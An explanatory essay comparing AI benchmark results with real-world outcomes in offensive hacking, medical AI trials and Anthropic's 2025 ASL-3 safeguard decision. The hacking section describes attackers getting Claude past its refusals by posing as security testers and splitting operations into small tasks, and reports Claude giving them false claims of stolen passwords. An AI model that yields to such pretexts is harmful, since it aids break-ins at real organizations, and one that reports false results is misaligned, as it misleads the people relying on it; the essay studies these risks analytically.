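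In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of 15 one-day vulnerabilities, along with web search and tools for running code. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%), while nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none. The 87% is based on the best of five attempts, which raises any system's score. The success rate for a single attempt was 40%. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 even though it correctly identified five, so finding the flaw was not the only obstacle.

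The security researcher Chris Rohlf replied the same month with *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Most of the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data, but the model could search the web. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, often through the first search result. He concluded that GPT-4 was combining existing material and had not shown a new ability to analyze software. Outsiders could not check this because Fang and colleagues had not released their code or the model's outputs, and offered the prompt only on request.

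Rohlf was right that the experiment did not show GPT-4 could work out exploits on its own. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) had also found no evidence that language models could get through several phases of an attack without human help. Both assessments were sound for the models of early 2024, but anyone who used them to predict what models could do in 2026 would have been badly wrong. A failed drug is still the same molecule two years later, whereas new models soon replaced GPT-4.

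### From contest puzzles to real software

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, borrowed from contests for human hackers. The player breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used them since 2023. No model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

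Someone solving a contest puzzle knows it contains a flaw, but real software may contain none, or one that nobody has noticed for years. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, came closer to real conditions. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects without human help. The organizers planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many there were. The table combines figures from DARPA (2024), DARPA's later results and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

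| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The percentages are less certain than the counts. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 known flaws in the final, which would make 54 only 77% of the total. The two rounds also used different software, so some of the improvement may be due to easier flaws.

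DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which is not the cost of finding a new flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing in total, enough for roughly 2,400 successes at $152 each. There were only 72 distinct flaws, so the average must count the same flaws many times, as different teams found, described or repaired them. Dividing the total by 72 gives about $5,000 per flaw. A single team would probably pay less than that, because seven teams were searching the same code.

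The 18 real flaws are the best evidence from the contest, because nobody had planted them. DARPA then offered the finalists bonuses for using their systems on important software outside the contest. By March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Success at finding flaws in the contest did therefore carry over to real software.

### Simulated company networks

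Besides finding a flaw, an attacker breaking into a network must move from one computer to another, collect passwords and recover from dead ends. AISI tests whether models can do this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through by itself. The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

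| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 9.8 steps on average, or 16 with a larger budget |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 attempts |

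The budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt. The AI Security Institute found that increasing it tenfold improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker with enough money can do this without technical skill, so a test with a small budget can badly understate what a model can do for a well-funded attacker.

Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones. It took the AI Security Institute (AISI) five months to build, follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models got in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. News coverage concentrated on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run is a better guide. It took 15.4 hours and cost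 $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this particular network. If the true success rate were below 78%, such a streak would happen less than one time in twenty. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks, just as 12 blood samples from one patient are weak evidence about other patients. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started with a foothold inside the network, although they had no passwords.

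AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, and it has underestimated progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models then beat that trend, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. These estimates have large margins of error, partly because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But AISI's forecasts have repeatedly been too low, whereas forecasts about promising drugs are usually too optimistic.

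### Break-ins at real organizations

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

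Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and prepare an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. People also chose the targets and decided when to go ahead, so they mattered more than their 10 to 20% share of the tactical work suggests.

Claude also gave the attackers false reports. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a major discovery. The attackers had to check everything it told them, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False claims do no harm in a capture-the-flag puzzle, because the grader rejects wrong flags.

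SC Media, a security publication, puts the success rate at roughly 10 to 17% and says this could reflect either good defenses or the limits of the AI. Even so, the attackers achieved more than tests of the model alone would have suggested. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from about the same time, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert up to 16 minutes. The attackers got around this kind of limit by splitting each operation into small tasks and checking the results themselves. AISI also deliberately used a small budget for its estimate.

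Later cases follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reports that in several of them, groups of AI agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and copied data, while people mostly chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group with links to the Russian state had planned or begun operations against more than 20 organizations. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are or how often they fail.

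### Why hacking tests carry over better

A copy of a program in a test is identical to the copy that a company runs, whereas a stroke in a young rat differs from a stroke in a 71-year-old person. A flaw that a model finds in the test copy also exists in every system with that version and similar settings. The attacker also doesn't need the manual skills that held back novices in the virology laboratory.

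Success in hacking is also unusually clear. Maintainers rejected many AI patches that had passed every automatic test, some only because the code was badly written. Nobody needs to maintain an attacker's code, so badly written code that gains access still fully succeeds. Gaining control of a practice machine, the surrogate in a hacking test, is therefore very close to the true endpoint of gaining control of a real one.

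Clear feedback also helps during the attack. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. With one try at each step, it completes the attack only 11% of the time. If it can tell when a step has failed and try up to three times, it passes each step 99.2% of the time and completes the attack 92% of the time. A failed login is obvious at once, whereas a researcher whose cells have died may need weeks to find out which step went wrong.

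Attempts are also cheap. A typical run against a network like Zero Energy costs $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60. A phase 3 trial takes years, so a drug company can't run it 60 times and keep the one that worked.

### What the tests leave out

These advantages depend on being able to fail without consequences. AISI's ranges have no security staff watching for intruders, and in The Last Ones, setting off alarms carries no penalty. On a real network, a failed attempt may get the attacker locked out.

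A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability q, and otherwise fails unnoticed so that the attacker can try again. Only a success or a detection ends the attack, so

chance of eventually getting in = p ÷ (p + q)

| Success per attempt | Detection per attempt | Chance of eventually getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
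| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

Even a poor attacker eventually gets into a network with no defenders, but good defenders make repeated attempts much less useful. An attacker who doesn't care which organization to rob can still move on to another. If the attacker had a 20% chance of breaking into each organization, 30 targets would yield six break-ins on average. Detection therefore protects a single organization better than it protects organizations as a whole.

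Some evidence comes from networks with defenses. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on one and scored them from the network's security logs, so false claims of success earned no credit. Booz Allen reports that all but one of the models got in and four gained full control. However, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking of the models no longer held once inexpensive supporting software was added. A model's score without such software is thus a poor guide to what the model could do for an attacker who has the software.

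The AI Security Institute also tested several models for two weeks on a working copy of its own cloud platform. It says this helped its staff find and fix several real faults. But a model that can find a weakness may not be able to exploit it undetected.

Many tests also give the model its first foothold, which real attackers have to get themselves, for instance by tricking an employee. Zero Energy has no employees to trick and no cloud systems, which removes some ways in but also makes the network easier to search.

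Attackers need access to a capable model, too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the safeguards that would normally make GPT-6.2 Astra refuse much of this work, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. Such restrictions delay attackers for a limited time. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

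Finally, a test comes with a motive built in, since the model is told to attack and someone pays for the attempt. No benchmark can measure how many people want to break into a hospital and would risk prison to do so.

### How much AI helps people hack

At AISI's request, RAND has run the largest randomized trial of how much AI helps people hack (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND recruited 157 people, either novices or people with technical backgrounds, and gave half of them access to AI models from 2025. Participants attempted three complete attacks on practice systems between September 2025 and January 2026.

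On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If half the participants were novices, for example, each group would have had about 39 of them, and the standard error of the 18-point difference could be about 11 points. The models also refused to answer at least one question from half their users, so a determined attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

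Smaller and less controlled studies also found some benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple hacking tasks, and those with AI-written code got almost one step further on average. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 120 teams using AI agents completed more challenges than 958 human-only teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI teams may have had better hackers.

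RAND's result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two Anthropic models available in April 2026. Their prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours.

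The two studies used models of different ages and also left different amounts of work to people. In the trial, people had to understand a chatbot's advice, decide what to do and carry it out. An agent does all of that itself, so a novice who can install it no longer needs most of the skills novices lack. A forecaster who read only the randomized trial, usually the better kind of evidence, would have seriously underestimated what novices could do by the time the trial appeared in May 2026.

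### Whether attacks have changed

Those who think incidents lag behind capability can point out that none of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the company's strongest models. Criminals need time to get a new model and build tools around it, and victims may take months to notice a break-in, so the public record mostly describes older systems. On this view, the lack of a visible wave of attacks is weak evidence that AI lacks the capability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued a warning without waiting for such a wave. Its December 2026 publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warns that AI progress has changed the risks for every organization.

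Others think better benchmark scores have so far had little effect on real attacks. A well-resourced state group spied on companies before it had AI, and might have broken into the same organizations without Claude. The group relied mostly on common open-source tools, which defenders already know. Anthropic describes AI's contribution in terms of speed, scale and depth, but its cases have no comparison group. Aguirre and colleagues recommend building a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious activity, which suggests nobody yet has good figures for AI's effect on real attacks.

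Defenders use the same models as attackers. If defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, models could become much better at hacking without any increase in successful attacks. The technology would still have a real effect, but incident counts would not show it.

The evidence supports the first view on capability but leaves the amount of harm uncertain. Models have already found real flaws and helped break into real organizations, so the test results carry over to real networks, at least against weaker targets. Nobody has measured how many more attacks succeed because of AI. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they should match Mythos Preview's April 2026 abilities by about November, although a model that far above the trend may take longer to match. If successful attacks on poorly defended organizations do not rise noticeably in 2027, it will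 be much harder to argue that incidents merely lag behind capability.

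## AI in medicine: from test accuracy to patients

Medicine offers better evidence of AI's real effects than hacking does, because researchers have run randomized trials of several AI systems and measured missed cancers, failed treatments and wrong decisions. A breast screening system did well in one of these trials. Chatbots for the public and an assistant for clinic staff had also looked good in early tests, but their benefits to patients have been much harder to find.

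### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient. Participants named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

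The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they got the full scenario and worked alone, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included one. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

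Even without users, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so their ability to name a condition was a poor surrogate for their ability to give good advice.

### Where the answer got lost

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) splits the fall from 95% to 34% into steps.

| Who describes the case | Who gives the answer | Relevant condition named |
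|---|---|---|
| A doctor, in full | The model | 95% |
| A participant, in one message | The model | 83% |
| A participant, in a conversation | The model | 64% |
| A participant, in a conversation | The participant | 34% |

About half of the loss comes from how people describe their symptoms and how the conversation goes, which a benchmark built from real conversations could reveal. Researchers can detect the other half only by recording what people decide afterwards. The split is approximate because changing the conditions in a different order could alter it.

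Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. In 16, the opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Some models started with the right answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. Two users sent the model very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

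Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% of the conditions correct. Like the novices in the virology laboratory, most participants seem to have been unable to tell good advice from bad.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, so the gap for real patients could be larger or smaller. Real patients have more reason to read carefully and can check how a symptom feels. But the participants had all the relevant facts in front of them, whereas real patients may not know which facts matter.

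### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario. An exam question already contains the relevant symptoms, so it can't test whether a model would have asked about them.

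Developers often use a second language model to play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients to diagnose were no easier for people, but with only ten scenarios per model and wide margins of error, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. Three models are also too few to show whether better benchmark scores generally lead to better results for users. The study found no sign that they do, since Command R+ scored lowest when working alone but mentioned a relevant condition to its users most often.

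### Newer models

The participants used 2024 models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. A Chinese trial comparing DeepSeek models with search engines finished in July 2025, according to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025). It planned to enroll 6,360 people, but no results seem to have appeared.

Better interviewing could recover some of the lost information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five AI agents. One answered whatever the user asked, while the other four gathered more information before giving a diagnosis. Among users who reported their own doctor's diagnosis, the four interviewing agents included it in their top five suggestions about 75% of the time. On average, they were 28% more accurate than the agent that let users lead. The study didn't measure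 what users did next, so it doesn't show whether the final drop from 64% to 34% has shrunk.

Consumer chatbots still tend to rely on the user to volunteer relevant information. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models available in July 2026 four vague openings, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." In 9 of 12 cases, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The patient who reported vomiting has diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose, which could be fatal, but none of the models began by asking about chronic illness or medication.

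The 9 cases fell to zero when the models received a short instruction to ask questions first. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. The test was tiny and had no human users, but it suggests that part of the problem is elicitation, which a developer can fix without a better model.

AI systems may still need more medical knowledge. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to evaluate a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The test involved no untrained users, so their mistakes can't explain this result.

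Trained users can gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases. Those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students using the model had a complete case to give it and enough training to judge its answer.

### The Epic sepsis model

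An older failure involved a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, offered them the model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At a typical alert setting, it flagged 18% of the stays but missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

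One problem was that the model used information such as orders for antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. Even an accurate alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than guessing.

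Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply to a product that Epic has since replaced, and they provide little evidence about language models.

### AI in breast screening

Sweden invites women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

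About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists therefore did about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which matches the trial's reported 44% drop in reading workload.

Screening also found more cancers in the AI group. But detection is a surrogate for benefit, because screening helps only if finding a cancer earlier changes what happens to the patient. Some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. These include cancers that screening missed and that soon became a problem.

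*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The table also includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
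|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. They showed that radiologists using AI can do a little over half the usual reading without missing many more dangerous cancers, though not that AI reduces interval cancers. The reduced workload matters a great deal where radiologists are scarce.

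The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. The rates in the table imply about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by about 75 too. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, they fell by only about 33. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced later or never, unless the AI group happened to have more cancers to begin with.

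Catching a slow-growing cancer one screening earlier may still save a life. The AI group's interval cancers also included fewer invasive tumors (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones. A trial would have to follow the women for many more years to find out whether fewer of them die of breast cancer.

A software update can also improve detection with no sign of benefit for interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested an older and a newer version of one model on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%.

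The gain in cancer detection has held up well, whereas striking early results often shrink. It was about 20% among the first 80,033 women in the trial, as *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, and 29% in the full group. Screening programs in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI. Denmark's detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after it adopted AI, and Germany's was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither program randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

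### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, reads the officers' notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. In July 2025 OpenAI and Penda published a study of nearly 40,000 visits, in which the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

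One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she "would have missed on any other day," but a single case doesn't show how often the tool helps.

A randomized trial then tested whether patients got better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts who did not know which officers had used AI rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in a sample of visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI on all three. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of patients in the group without it.

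After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. This estimate favors AI, although the raw percentages do not. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics. AI users saw 329 of the 353 patients at one clinic and 90 of the 675 at another.

AI can appear to increase treatment failures overall, even when it reduces them at every clinic, if the clinicians using it treat more of the sicker patients. In an invented example, clinicians using AI at a clinic with sicker patients treat 800 people, and treatment fails for 3% of them. Other clinicians there treat 200, with a 4% failure rate. At a second clinic, clinicians using AI treat 200 people with a 0.5% failure rate, while the others treat 800 with a 1% failure rate. The clinicians using AI have lower failure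 rates at both clinics, but their overall rate is 2.5%, compared with 1.6% for the others.

The adjusted estimate is that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial was too small to establish whether AI reduced failures. A simple trial would need almost 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, and this one had about 4,700. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

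Better decisions might make little difference to patients because many people who visit a clinic would recover anyway. Some good advice also failed to reach patients, as happened with the public. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers fully followed only 20% of the warnings and ignored 23%. The higher ratings may also partly reflect better writing, since the trial found no clear improvement in how officers used antibiotics and malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure.

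### How close the early tests were to practice

The early evidence for these systems differed in how closely it matched the work they would later do.

| System | Same task? | Same users? | Same place in the workflow? | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reading | Yes | Yes, radiologists | Mostly | Less reading, more cancers found, interval cancers no more than 20% higher |
| Epic sepsis model | Partly | No users | No, it counted predictions made after doctors had acted | Much lower accuracy |
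| Chatbots for the public | No, the cases were complete | No users | No | No better than people's usual sources |
| AI Consult | Yes | Yes, clinical officers | Yes | Better notes, no proven benefit to patients |

AI had a great advantage in reading mammograms because the image contains everything it needs. Nobody has to describe the image, and a radiologist who has read thousands of others judges the result. The early claims were also modest. In one study cited in *ESR Essentials*, AI support raised radiologists' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had already tested the AI on the hardest cases, the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers.

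The early study of AI Consult matched practice in all three respects, and it correctly predicted that the trial would find better clinical decisions. It had not established an effect on patients' health, so it could not predict one. Even in a realistic setting, the surrogate, here better clinical decisions, still has to be validated, as CAST showed for heart drugs.

### Releasing medical AI in stages

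A developer can learn about real use before a full trial by releasing a system gradually under supervision. In Google's first clinic study, physicians watched an AI take medical histories from 98 patients. They never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set beforehand, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With a sample this small, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%.

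A regulator could also introduce AI into ordinary care in stages. For example, it might let an AI prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review the AI's decisions after they were made for the next 400. After that, physicians would check a weekly sample.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones.

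| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

That is reasonable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. A pilot for blood thinners or insulin would need far more patients at each stage, because one error in 1,000 could kill someone.

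The physicians' approval is also a surrogate. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept a prescription they would not have written. The regulator could measure this effect by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. It would also have to follow up with patients to learn whether their skin improved, and compare them with similar patients who saw a doctor.

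The weekly sample is valuable because the system may change after the 500th patient. Suppose an update causes serious errors in 1% of prescriptions and physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. They have an 18% chance of seeing an error in the first week and an 87% chance within ten weeks. If the AI treated 1,000 patients a week, about 100 people would have received a bad prescription by then. Physicians should therefore go back to approving every prescription after a major update.

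## Anthropic's 2025 decision to activate ASL-3 safeguards: acting on early evidence near a threshold

A clinic that adopts an AI tool too early may harm its patients, so it has good reason to wait for a trial. Anthropic had reason not to wait when it was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model could help people make biological weapons, though they had not established that it could. Waiting for proof would have meant selling the model with weaker safeguards, so the company applied stronger ones straight away.

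Anthropic calls the stronger set of safeguards ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which relied largely on training models to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's announcement, ASL-3 adds classifiers, programs that monitor questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. It also includes more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

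### The threshold and the evidence

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 sets the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A basic background means something like an undergraduate science degree, and the baseline for comparison is what such people could do with 2023 tools.

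Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The company therefore designed most of its tests to rule the ability out. Tests that would show a model had crossed the threshold are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

The most informative test was a trial in which people planned, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant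 made at least one critical error.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic had classed an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable risk, and five times or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4 was only just within the acceptable range. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have put the model above 2.8.

These groups are too small to settle such a narrow difference. The system card gives each of the two averages a margin of 13 points. If that margin is the spread among individual participants, which is the most favorable reading, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. On other readings, the interval is wider.

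The trial also could not have reached the upper line, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have been only four times as good. Anthropic's alternative standard, a gain of 80 percentage points, was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore have produced a reassuring or inconclusive result, but not one showing that Opus 4 was dangerous by the company's own standard.

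Other tests disagreed with one another.

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five tries |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as an earlier model had been |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beats experts on more than 80% | Beat them on 17 of 33 |
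| Four quizzes on laboratory biology | At least human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many people. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 after concluding that it was below the threshold, but could not conclude that Opus 4 was below it too.

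OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

### Why the costs of error reverse

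In the drug cases, the serious mistake was believing an early result. AstraZeneca spent years testing NXY-059 in thousands of patients, and doctors prescribed heart-rhythm drugs that killed some of the people who took them. A developer that wrongly believes its model is dangerous pays for classifiers it didn't need and blocks some legitimate questions from biologists, but if it wrongly believes the model is safe, someone may use it to kill a great many people.

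A simple rule captures the difference:

act if probability × harm > cost of safeguards

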